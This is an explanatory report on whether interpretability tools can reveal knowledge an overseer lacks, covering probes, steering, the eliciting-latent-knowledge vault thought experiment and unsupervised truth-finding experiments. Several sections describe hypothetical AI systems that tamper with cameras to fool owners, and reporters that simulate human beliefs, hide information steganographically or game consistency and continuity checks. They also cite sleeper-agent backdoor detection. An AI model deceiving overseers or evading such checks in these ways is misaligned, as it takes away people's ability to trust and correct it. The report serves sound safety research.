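# Can an interpretability tool report knowledge its overseer does not already have?

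## The model, the explainer and the overseer

Interpretability is the field of artificial intelligence research that studies the quantities a neural network computes between its input and its output, and what those quantities represent. The field exists because nobody writes a network's solution by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. An interpretability tool turns some of these internal quantities into something a person can read, such as a score, a label or an English sentence.

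People using an interpretability tool often know what to look for and only want to check whether it is there. Finding something they did not know to look for is harder. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that when an AI system outperforms the tools people have designed for a scientific field, it probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. Networks that predict protein structure are one of their examples. AI safety researchers worry about such latent knowledge, meaning information that a model represents and uses but does not state in its output. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that if systems come to know things that people do not, people cannot be sure of recovering that knowledge. This worry has recently become more practical. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities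 update*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves people less of that reasoning to read.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation in which a series of layers transforms input numbers into output numbers. Training adjusts the constants in the calculation, called parameters or weights, until the output is good.

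*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model processes the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) transforms each token's list separately. The model then uses the last token's list from the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. In the first phase of training, the procedure gives the model the opening of a real passage and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next.

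Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write one layer as

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

Each layer adds its contribution to a running total. The total $h_{\ell}$ at a given layer, for a given piece of input, is an activation, which is a list of numbers that runs to thousands in a real model. Anyone with access to the model can read every number exactly, which is more than a neuroscientist can hope for with a brain, but the numbers alone explain almost nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say the strange part of the science is that the lowest level is completely known while the behaviour remains obscure.

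One reason is that single numbers in the list seldom have a single meaning. The same artificial neuron may respond to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein give a simplified example with only two numbers per activation, so that each sentence the model reads can be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper. If the dots for true sentences gather at one end of the sheet and the dots for false ones at the other, an arrow from the false dots to the true ones is a candidate for the model's representation of truth. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in this way, but some do not, and Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation rather than a law.

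### Probes and steering

The simplest tool for finding a direction is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A researcher collects inputs for which the answer is known, say a thousand sentences marked as past or present tense, runs the model on each and records the activation $h$ at one layer. The researcher then fits a small classifier

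$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the numbers to be learned and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. The target model itself does not change. If the classifier predicts the tense of sentences outside its training set, the activation contains information about tense. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives this an exact sense: training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the activation and the property, that is, how much knowing the one reduces uncertainty about the other.

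People normally supply the labels, but labels can sometimes help detect behaviour they don't cover. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The researchers took the average activation for prompts in which the model says yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for prompts in which it says no. None of these prompts contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99% (the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input above a random untriggered one). MacDiarmid and colleagues preferred the explanation that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If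 so, the result is weak evidence that this direction represents the model's awareness of danger.

A probe's success can also be misleading, because a powerful enough classifier may compute the property itself from partial information in the activation, or memorise noise. One remedy is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. Another is to keep the probe simple, which is why linear probes remain popular.

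Even a good probe leaves open whether the network does anything with what the probe found. Steering is a test of that. In the recipe that Turner and colleagues set out in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the experimenter runs the model on two contrasting prompts, records the activation at the same layer in each, and subtracts one from the other to get a vector $v$. The experimenter then runs the model on a third prompt, adds a multiple of $v$ at that layer,

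$$\tilde{h} = h + c\,v,$$

and lets the computation continue. If the output shifts in the expected way, the direction has some causal influence. Arditi and colleagues built such a vector from requests that a model refuses and requests it carries out, and found that interventions along it strongly changed how often the model refused.

The reverse experiment removes the component of $h$ along a direction and tests whether performance drops. A null result proves little, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Positive results from steering also need careful interpretation, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. A direction that works on one kind of prompt also often fails on another.

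### The route from activation to decision

Using an interpretability tool involves three parties. The target model is the network whose activations are being studied. The explainer is the person, program or second model that turns those activations into a readable report. The overseer is the person or institution that reads the report and has to act on it. Knowledge can be lost or added both when it passes from the target model to the explainer and when it passes from the explainer to the overseer. These two steps are easy to miss in a small laboratory, where one researcher may be both explainer and overseer.

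The explainer first loses information because it typically reads one layer at one token, while the relevant information may be spread over many. The form of its report then discards most of what remains. A probe for tense, for example, returns only a tense, whatever else the activation holds. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. One is to start from a concept people already have and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, as a probe does. The other is to break the network into parts first and then work out what each part is for. Sparse autoencoders take the second approach. They learn a large dictionary of directions without labels, though someone must still name each direction.

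Information that an explainer adds is harder to notice than information it loses. Some recent explainers are language models that take in an activation and write a description of it, and a language model can write a plausible description of nearly anything. Barez and colleagues warn that such an explainer may reconstruct the target model's original input from the activation and then infer the rest, as a reader of the prompt could. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that their training method does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, although they find the explanations informative. Privileged information is information in a report that comes from the target model's internals and that nobody could have inferred from the input alone. A confabulation is a claim that corresponds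 to nothing in the activation or the input.

The overseer then interprets the report using their own vocabulary. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) discusses a unit in a language model that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its value tracked whether a text was favourable or unfavourable. The name was reasonable, but it can lead readers to assume that the unit follows human sentiment in cases nobody has examined. Hewitt and colleagues think it probably departs from human sentiment in systematic ways.

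### Four things an overseer may lack

"Something the overseer did not know" can mean several things, and an explainer might succeed with one and fail with another. The literature has no settled names for them, and the division below is specific to this report.

The overseer may lack a fact that existing words can state. For example, a householder on holiday understands the sentence "my cellar has flooded" but does not know whether it is true. The thought experiment about a diamond in a guarded vault, which the work on eliciting latent knowledge made famous, is another example.

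The overseer may also know every term in a regularity without knowing the regularity itself. Suppose a bakery's loaves fail to rise on humid days, but only when the flour comes from one particular mill. The baker knows what humidity is and which mill supplied the flour, but has never connected the two. A tool that answers yes-or-no questions could confirm this pattern once the baker thought to ask about it. Finding the pattern unprompted is harder, because the number of possible combinations is enormous.

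Sometimes the overseer lacks a concept that a teacher could build out of concepts the overseer already has. Someone who knows how chess pieces move but has never heard of a fork can learn in one sentence that it is a position in which one piece attacks two others at once. Before that, they could not have asked whether a given position contained a fork. Researchers have looked for such concepts, new even to grandmasters, in the chess program AlphaZero.

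In the last case, a concept has a definition, but the definition is too long for anyone to use. For example, an image classifier might group pictures by a weighted sum over a hundred thousand small patterns of pixels, with no shorter rule that produces the same groups. Each term in the sum is ordinary arithmetic, but no person could hold the whole sum in mind, apply it to a new picture, or notice a mistake in it.

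A definition of this unusable kind always exists for anything a network computes, because the network's own parameters supply one, so it is trivial to say that a concept is definable in principle. Whether a concept is teachable depends on the length of its definition and on the learner. A beginner may be unable to learn a definition that a grandmaster absorbs in an afternoon.

Both kinds of missing concept arise when the model and the overseer have different ontologies. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations that a mind or a model uses to represent the world. The model and the overseer can use the same word for different categories, even if they agree on the label for ten thousand photographs. For example, Sharkey and colleagues cite research showing that image models recognise elephants more by the texture of the hide than by the shape of the animal.

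### Present, used, believed, true

A reader can also misunderstand what a correct report is about. Suppose a language model reads a hospital record and recommends a drug, and a probe on its activations indicates that the patient is allergic to penicillin. What has the overseer learned?

The explainer's report shows at least that the activation carries information about an allergy, but not that the recommendation depended on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander et al., 2020) compared models trained on an ordinary dataset with models trained on a control dataset in which a grammatical property such as tense could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. To show that the hospital model uses the allergy information, someone would have to alter or erase that part of the activation and see the recommendation change.

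Even if it does change, the model might be representing the allergy as something the referring doctor wrote, or as part of a case it is treating as fictional. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes believing from imagining on the grounds that both represent the world but only a belief is defective when it is false. Carrying information about the world is therefore not enough to make a state a belief.

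Herrmann and Levinstein try to make this testable. They count an internal representation as belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions: it is accurate on matters where the model ought to be right, it is coherent across negations and rewordings, it works in the same way across different subjects, and the model uses it to produce its output. The first condition is a problem for an overseer who hopes to learn something new, because accuracy can only be measured where people already agree on the answer. A test set cannot include "humans have free will" or "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", and on the sentences it can include, truth coincides with other properties, such as acceptance by the scientific community. A probe may have learned to detect one of those properties instead of truth.

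This has happened with a property much cruder than scientific consensus. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that identified true statements with high accuracy on datasets without negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences of the form "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance, even after the probes had received some training on other negated sentences. Coherence can be checked without knowing any answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, even if no one knows which. But coherence is not enough to identify the truth, because too many other sets of claims are also coherent. What most Westerners believe, for instance, may be nearly as coherent as the truth.

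Finally, the model may use the allergy and treat it as a fact when it is false, because the record was wrong or the model misread it. Even a perfect report of what the model treats as true would then include the error.

### The question in exact form

Suppose a target model represents some fact or regularity, uses it, treats it as true, and is right, while the overseer does not know it and cannot check it independently when the report arrives. Can an explainer produce a report that lets the overseer come to know it, and that would have been different if the model had represented the matter differently given the same input? The requirement that the report depend on the model's representation excludes an explainer that guesses well from the prompt. Concepts are neither true nor false, so for a concept, being right means that it picks out a pattern really present in the world, and coming to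 know it means being able to apply it to new cases.

Hewitt and colleagues expect any explainer restricted to existing human vocabulary to be limited in what it can explain, because machines and people form different concepts and the gap is likely to widen as machines improve. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. An intermediate position is that existing words can express any concept, provided the overseer accepts very long descriptions.

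## Why training on human answers may only return human beliefs

One way to find out what a model represents is to train an explainer on questions whose answers people know, and hope that it also answers correctly when they don't. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, gives the best-known argument that this may fail. The failure can happen even if every training answer is correct, and testing the explainer on cases people can judge would not reveal it.

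### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

In the thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch through a camera but cannot follow most of what the machinery does. The system therefore includes a predictor, a neural network that uses recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

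Some sequences produce a good video without keeping the diamond safe. One might leave a fake on the pedestal, and another might cover the camera with a screen showing the untouched room. The owner would rate these videos as highly as a video of the safe diamond. More cameras would help, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu do not want the owner's safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

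The predictor, however, probably represents the tampering, because it could hardly predict what the camera will show after a thief puts up a screen without taking the screen into account. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer based on what the predictor represents, the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

They therefore add a second network, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal state. The predictor is the target model here, the reporter is the explainer and the owner is the overseer. The training questions are about scenes that people can judge with confidence, for example because a weak AI operated the vault and any tampering was clumsy.

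To see what the reporter might learn, they suppose that the predictor and the owner both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The owner's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

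A direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the owner's variable to match. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If $z$ is the predictor's internal state, $v(z)$ the video it predicts and $a$ the actions, the two answers to a question $q$ are

$$A_{\text{translator}} = g\big(q,\, t(z)\big), \qquad A_{\text{simulator}} = g\big(q,\, i(v(z), a)\big).$$

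Here $t$ translates the predictor's state into the owner's variables, $i$ is the inference a person would make from the video and the actions, and $g$ computes the answer from the result. The translator gives the answer the owner should believe, while the simulator gives the answer the owner would believe based on the video and the actions.

### A tie on ten thousand scenes

Suppose the training set has 10,000 scenes, and people correctly judge whether the diamond is still in the vault in every one. The loss is the share of wrong answers.

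| Kind of scene | Number | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | 9,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | 950 | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it after clumsy, visible tampering | 50 | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | 4, outside the training set | no | no | yes |

Both reporters have zero loss on the training set. On the four remaining scenes, the translator makes no mistakes and the simulator makes four. More scenes of the first three kinds would never distinguish the two reporters.

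Adding the four scenes to the training set would make matters worse, because the person labelling them would write "yes" each time. The translator would then have four apparent errors in 10,004 and the simulator none, so training would favour the simulator. Even one confident human mistake would be enough to break the tie this way. Christiano, Cotra and Xu regard such labelling errors as the more tractable part of the problem. A reporter that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, and overseers could recheck the few examples that most influence the reporter. Even with perfect data, the two reporters would still tie, and the outcome would depend on which one the training procedure is more likely to find.

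### Why a larger predictor may favour the simulator

At first sight the translator looks simpler. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about vaults, thieves and cameras, while a translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. This suggests adding a penalty for complexity. If $L(R)$ is a reporter's loss, $C(R)$ its complexity and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty, training would minimise

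$$L(R) + \lambda\, C(R).$$

When both losses are zero, the complexity penalty selects the simpler reporter. The simulator's complexity depends on human reasoning, so it stays the same however large the predictor becomes. The translator's complexity depends on how much the predictor's variables differ from the owner's. To use invented figures, suppose the simulator takes 10 million numbers to specify and the translator for a small predictor takes 1 million. If the translator grows in proportion to the predictor, a predictor twenty times larger needs a translator of 20 million numbers, and the penalty now selects the simulator. The argument requires only that the simulator's size is fixed and the translator's has no obvious upper limit.

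The 2021 report gives a more exact example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. In the example, people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From these totals they infer objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. The predictor tracks individual cells. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, whereas a simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave. As the objects get bigger, the stored patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, but the rules grow more slowly, so at some size the simulator may become simpler than the translator.

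Limiting the reporter's computing time is a better idea, because the translator can reuse the predictor's inferences about what happened, while the simulator has to make its own from scratch. But looking up an answer in an enormous predictor may also take a long time, and human inference about the training scenes may be fairly easy. Very hard inferences, such as reading an encrypted message, might be too hard for both reporters and so give neither an advantage. Still, Christiano, Cotra and Xu could not rule out a cleverly chosen dataset on which the translator would be reliably faster.

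### Worst cases and narrow questions

These arguments show only that training could find the simulator, but for Christiano, Cotra and Xu that possibility is enough to reject a proposal. They describe their method as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a possible situation where it produces a bad reporter. The builder can reply that the situation is inconsistent or that training would still find the good reporter, but not merely that the situation is unlikely. They fear that a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after systems surpass people, leaving little time to find another. They also require that a solution add only slightly to the computation needed to train the system, because developers would otherwise be tempted to leave it out.

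The breaker must also show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that there is good reason to think the model represents the right answer. The clearest case is a model that correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while its reporter answers that the event did not happen.

The aim is also limited to correct answers to questions that already make sense to the overseer, in cases where anyone who knew what had happened would agree on the answer. The reporter does not have to explain new concepts. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and he answers 7 because of tiny machines in his neurons. The reporter is allowed to attribute this to chance, since Alice had no better explanation in mind. But if she asks him for the capital of France and a machine that has replaced part of his brain produces "Paris", a report that he answered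 from what he learned at school would be plainly false.

In the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra applies this to the vault. The thief may use technology that no person could follow, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone. Charlie Steiner objects there that even "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, so a powerful search might find cases where the human concept breaks down. The 2021 report gives a partial answer with the example of a chair that someone secretly replaces piece by piece. People may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it is false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it.

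Christiano, Cotra and Xu think narrow answers may be enough for safety, because people who remain safe and free to learn can settle harder questions later. Manipulation is a problem for this plan. Someone might choose an advertisement so skilfully that a person who watches it decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips, and no narrow question would reveal the cause. They suggest comparing what that person would have wanted after watching other advertisements, but say this idea needs much more work.

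Of the four things an overseer may lack, the argument is mainly about a fact that existing words can state, so the obstacle arises even when the overseer has no new words to learn. The argument also applies to an unnoticed regularity in familiar terms once somebody asks about it, but it does not cover finding the regularity unprompted. For example, a baker who trained a reporter on his own confident answers might get back his own wrong theory of why the loaves fail. New concepts, whether teachable or too long to use, are outside the narrow aim, although they may be part of the predictor's reasoning and make translation harder.

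### More capable judges

The training answers could instead come from people who know more. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool colleagues watching the camera, and then supply the true answers. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the scene wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

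But a better human simulator would also get it right, by checking all hundred flaws. It would reason like a tireless person using only ideas people already have. It would fail when a theft relied on something people don't understand, such as a physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. No operator could deliberately put such a theft in the training set.

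Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that people might be unable to do all the missing science even if they had honest and effective AI assistants. For some kinds of knowledge, training a network may take far fewer resources than making discoveries that people can follow. For example, a system that could predict a protein's shape and explain why it folds that way might cost far more to train than a future version of AlphaFold that only predicts the shape. If so, even judges with assistants would not understand part of what the predictor represents, and a reporter could simulate those judges instead of translating the predictor's knowledge.

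Imitative generalisation, a more speculative proposal, searches directly for the change to the human picture of the world that gives the best predictions. In the worst case, the picture that predicts best has no variables for diamonds or robbers, and people who adopted it could predict the video but could not say where the diamond was.

Better instruments have a similar problem. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) considers extra sensors whose readings only the judges see. A simulator could learn to predict those readings too, and then predict what a judge who had them all would conclude. Another idea is to have an AI design an experiment that exposes tampering, but an experiment can also tamper with an untouched vault and make it look suspicious. Suppose the overseer therefore counts only short experiments as evidence,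 and that tampering that took $10N + 100$ steps takes $N$ steps to expose. Exposing 200 steps of tampering would take only 10 steps, but exposing 1,100 would take 100, which is about as many as it takes to make an untouched vault look suspicious. The most thoroughly altered vaults would therefore be the hardest to tell from untouched ones.

### Penalties on how the reporter works

If better answers cannot distinguish a translator from a simulator, the overseer might look at how the reporter produces its answers. The predictor may represent the theft before it has worked out the whole video. A translator can answer from that early representation, but a simulator has to wait in case a later clue, such as a tear in the fake screen, reveals the theft. The overseer could therefore penalise reporters for relying on "downstream" variables, those the predictor computes late.

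The counterexample is a careful robber who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it is clear either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favours it, and it gives the wrong answer when the careful robber takes the diamond.

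Overseers could also penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator depends on how one predictor stores its information and would produce nonsense if that changed, but a simulator would still work as long as it could find the video. A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by running a few spot checks on the predictor's internals, then simulating a human if everything is in place and answering nonsensically if not. These checks add little complexity when the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of a great many atoms under a few physical laws would.

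Checks for consistency across many scenes are harder for a human simulator to get round. Suppose the vault stops the robber 1% of the time, and people also put the chance of camera tampering at 1%. Some action sequences contain a harmless-looking step X which, unknown to people, makes tampering much more likely. The predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49% when X is present. The diamond then looks safe in about half the scenes with X, while people would expect about 2%. For each of these videos, a human simulator treats it as equally likely that the vault worked or that someone tampered with the camera. Across all scenes with X, it gives each explanation a probability of about 25% on average, and it almost never reports both together. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time.

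The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of the scenes, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, which is what we would expect if the two reports were independent. An overseer could therefore penalise the simulator's strange pattern without knowing what happened in any single scene.

A more elaborate reporter could start from human simulation, look for suspicious patterns like this one, and adjust its answers to remove them. It would need to know where human expectations go wrong, but it might learn this from a model only twice the size of the human model, even when the predictor is a trillion times larger. Christiano, Cotra and Xu say this counterexample is far from conclusive, and they think some consistency check might still give translation a large advantage.

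### The prize entries

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited proposals from the public. Its *ELK prize results* records 197 entries and a total of $274,000 awarded across 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. A proposal won a prize if it overcame the counterexamples already listed, and the Center then described new ones.

Several entrants noticed that a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. If two scenes have identical footage but the diamond is stolen in only one, only the translator's answer changes. Rewarding answers that vary, or that are sensitive to the predictor's state, therefore seems to favour the translator. But a reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed, a starting value from which a program generates numbers that look random. If a person watching the footage would put the chance of theft at 10%,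 the reporter could answer "stolen" in one scene out of ten, depending on the last digit of some long sum of activations. Its answers would vary with the activations but not with whether the diamond was stolen. An explainer's report can therefore depend on the target model's internals without conveying anything the model represents about the question.

Another group of entries rewarded answers that a second AI could use, for example to reconstruct the predictor's activations. A reporter can earn this reward with arbitrary answers by hiding information in them, which is called steganography. It could send one bit by choosing between "the diamond is there" and "there is a diamond". If the overseer standardises the wording, the reporter can encode information in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The overseer can drop irrelevant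 questions like that one, but where tampering is possible, the video can't settle the relevant question of whether it has occurred.

Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, which training could encourage by penalising abrupt changes of answer when the activations barely change. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera during each of ten thefts, taking one second the first time and half as long each time after that. By the tenth theft, the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames. A human simulator reports the first nine thefts and then abruptly says the diamond is safe, while a translator reports all ten. However, a small change in activations may represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores something like sentences, inserting "not" is a small edit, but an accurate translator has to change its answer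 abruptly.

Abram Demski's proposal resembles a steering experiment. The overseer makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer from "safe" to "stolen", reruns the rest of the computation, and checks whether the other answers change sensibly. A bad reporter could pass this test by monitoring one fixed spot in the predictor. It would simulate a person watching the video unless that spot had been altered, in which case it would simulate a person who imagines that the diamond is gone. Altering that spot would be the smallest effective change, so the overseer would make it, and all the other answers would look sensible.

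Some entrants wanted to build up to a large predictor gradually, training a translator for a small one and adapting the translator as the predictor grew. This could fail if the predictor acquires a second way of predicting, say by cells as well as by objects. Adding a human simulator for the new method might be easier than translating it, and the reporter would then translate only some of the predictor's knowledge.

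Others proposed training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolating to a perfect one. But the reporter might instead learn to simulate an evaluator only somewhat better than any in the training data, who could still be fooled. Labelling each answer with the quality of its evaluator helps, but training doesn't determine how the reporter responds to a label too high for any real evaluator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly trains a language model across a range of oversight quality to elicit its knowledge of an ideal evaluator, and the same worry applies.

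### How far the counterexamples reach

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the "human simulator" problem applies to any reporter that works out answers for itself from the predictor's inputs, whether or not it reasons as a person would. Such a reporter may be aiming at the truth, even though the name can suggest a machine that tries to please people. But it has learned to reason only well enough for questions that people could answer, so it will not be able to answer much harder ones. Making the reporter try to be honest would not help, because the answers have to come from the predictor's knowledge.

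This wider class includes the explainers mentioned earlier that reconstruct the prompt and reason from it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu see interpretability as closely related to their problem. If one neuron represented whether the diamond was in the room, a researcher could read it, after checking that it did not represent whether people would think the diamond was there. But when a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the activations, a researcher looking for the concept may construct it instead of finding it. The researcher would then need a rule for choosing among interpretations, and a good enough rule could also be used to train an honest reporter.

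*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states part of the argument as a theorem. If a training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce one that simulates the evaluation process, even when every evaluation in training is correct. The theorem does not rule out strategies that favour honest agents for some other reason, and it does not show how often an indifferent strategy would go wrong. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead requires an AI to state the hidden variables in its reasoning as explicit sentences with consistent probabilities. This covers only knowledge the AI can put into words, and the paper acknowledges that the problem is not fully resolved.

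The main objection to this argument is that real training may never produce the reporters in the counterexamples. Some of them need elaborate machinery, such as coded instructions or a search for suspicious correlations, and ordinary training might find translation first. A language model that learned from human writing may also have concepts close enough to human ones for translation to stay simple. In its discussion of sensors and experiments, the Alignment Research Center claims only that the failures are possible and does not estimate their probability. The 2021 report also allows that training on easy questions might work in practice, and gives Christiano's estimate of perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

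Argument alone cannot settle how likely the failure is. It depends on how a trained reporter handles questions the supervisor cannot answer, which researchers can test on real models by withholding knowledge from the supervisor. For anyone who must act before the matter is settled, Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as dangerous if even one reports tampering. A reporter that simulates human answers is unlikely to report tampering when a person would not, so a single report deserves attention. The precaution works only if at least one reporter has learned to translate what the model knows.

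## Experiments in which the supervisor knows less than the model

Researchers can test how readouts behave beyond a supervisor's knowledge by withholding answers they already have. The supervisor is the person or weaker model that provides the training labels. Researchers train a probe or a larger model with no labels, poor labels or only easy ones, then score it against the withheld answers. The probe or model often recovers a good part of what the supervisor lacks, but in several experiments it also fails in ways the supervisor could not have noticed.

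### Finding truth without labels

One way to keep errors in human labels out of the explainer is to use no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this with contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that truth obeys rules that few other features in a model obey. For example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

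For each yes-no question $q_i$, the method builds one text that answers "Yes" ($x_i^+$) and one that answers "No" ($x_i^-$), and records the activation for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting which word came last. It then trains a linear probe, whose output $p$ lies between 0 and 1, to minimise

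$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that answered 0.5 to everything would also meet this condition, so the term with the minimum penalises that. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". Its loss on this pair is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a probe that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25, and neither calculation uses the correct answer.

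The formula also leaves open which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave higher accuracy, which uses a little information from the correct labels, although they also describe a way to choose without labels. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The researchers also tried to induce more wrong answers by starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This did not affect most models, but the direct accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate on the same model, at 83.8%.

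A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. It could instead track any property that divides the questions in two, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If $h(q_i)$ is 1 when question $q_i$ has the property and 0 when it does not, then a probe with $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$ makes both terms zero for every question, which is the lowest possible loss. The theorem does not show that a linear probe could compute such a property or that training would find such a probe. Which probe training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

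Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues showed that the prominent feature need not be the truth. They gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. The unsupervised methods fell to chance accuracy (50%) on the reviews, and many CCS probes instead predicted with 100% accuracy which word had been added. In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted that opinion. An ordinary probe trained with labels still worked well in these experiments, so the activations still contained the answer.

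The probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could get the same score by checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. They ran another test in which Alice never stated her opinion on the item being classified. The examples in the prompt showed her classifying texts correctly except those about companies, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate. Representing what many different people believe would help a language model predict what they write, and adding more consistency rules might not separate those beliefs from the model's own.

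Later work has tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm* (*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, 2024) removes distracting features by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. A larger improvement came from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, who dropped the probe and searched directly for a good set of labels. Their score for a labelled dataset $D$ is

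$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\big) - I(D),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$, $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. A high score means that the model can predict each label from the others, as it could if they all followed one concept it had already learned. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for CCS and 92.0% for training on correct labels.

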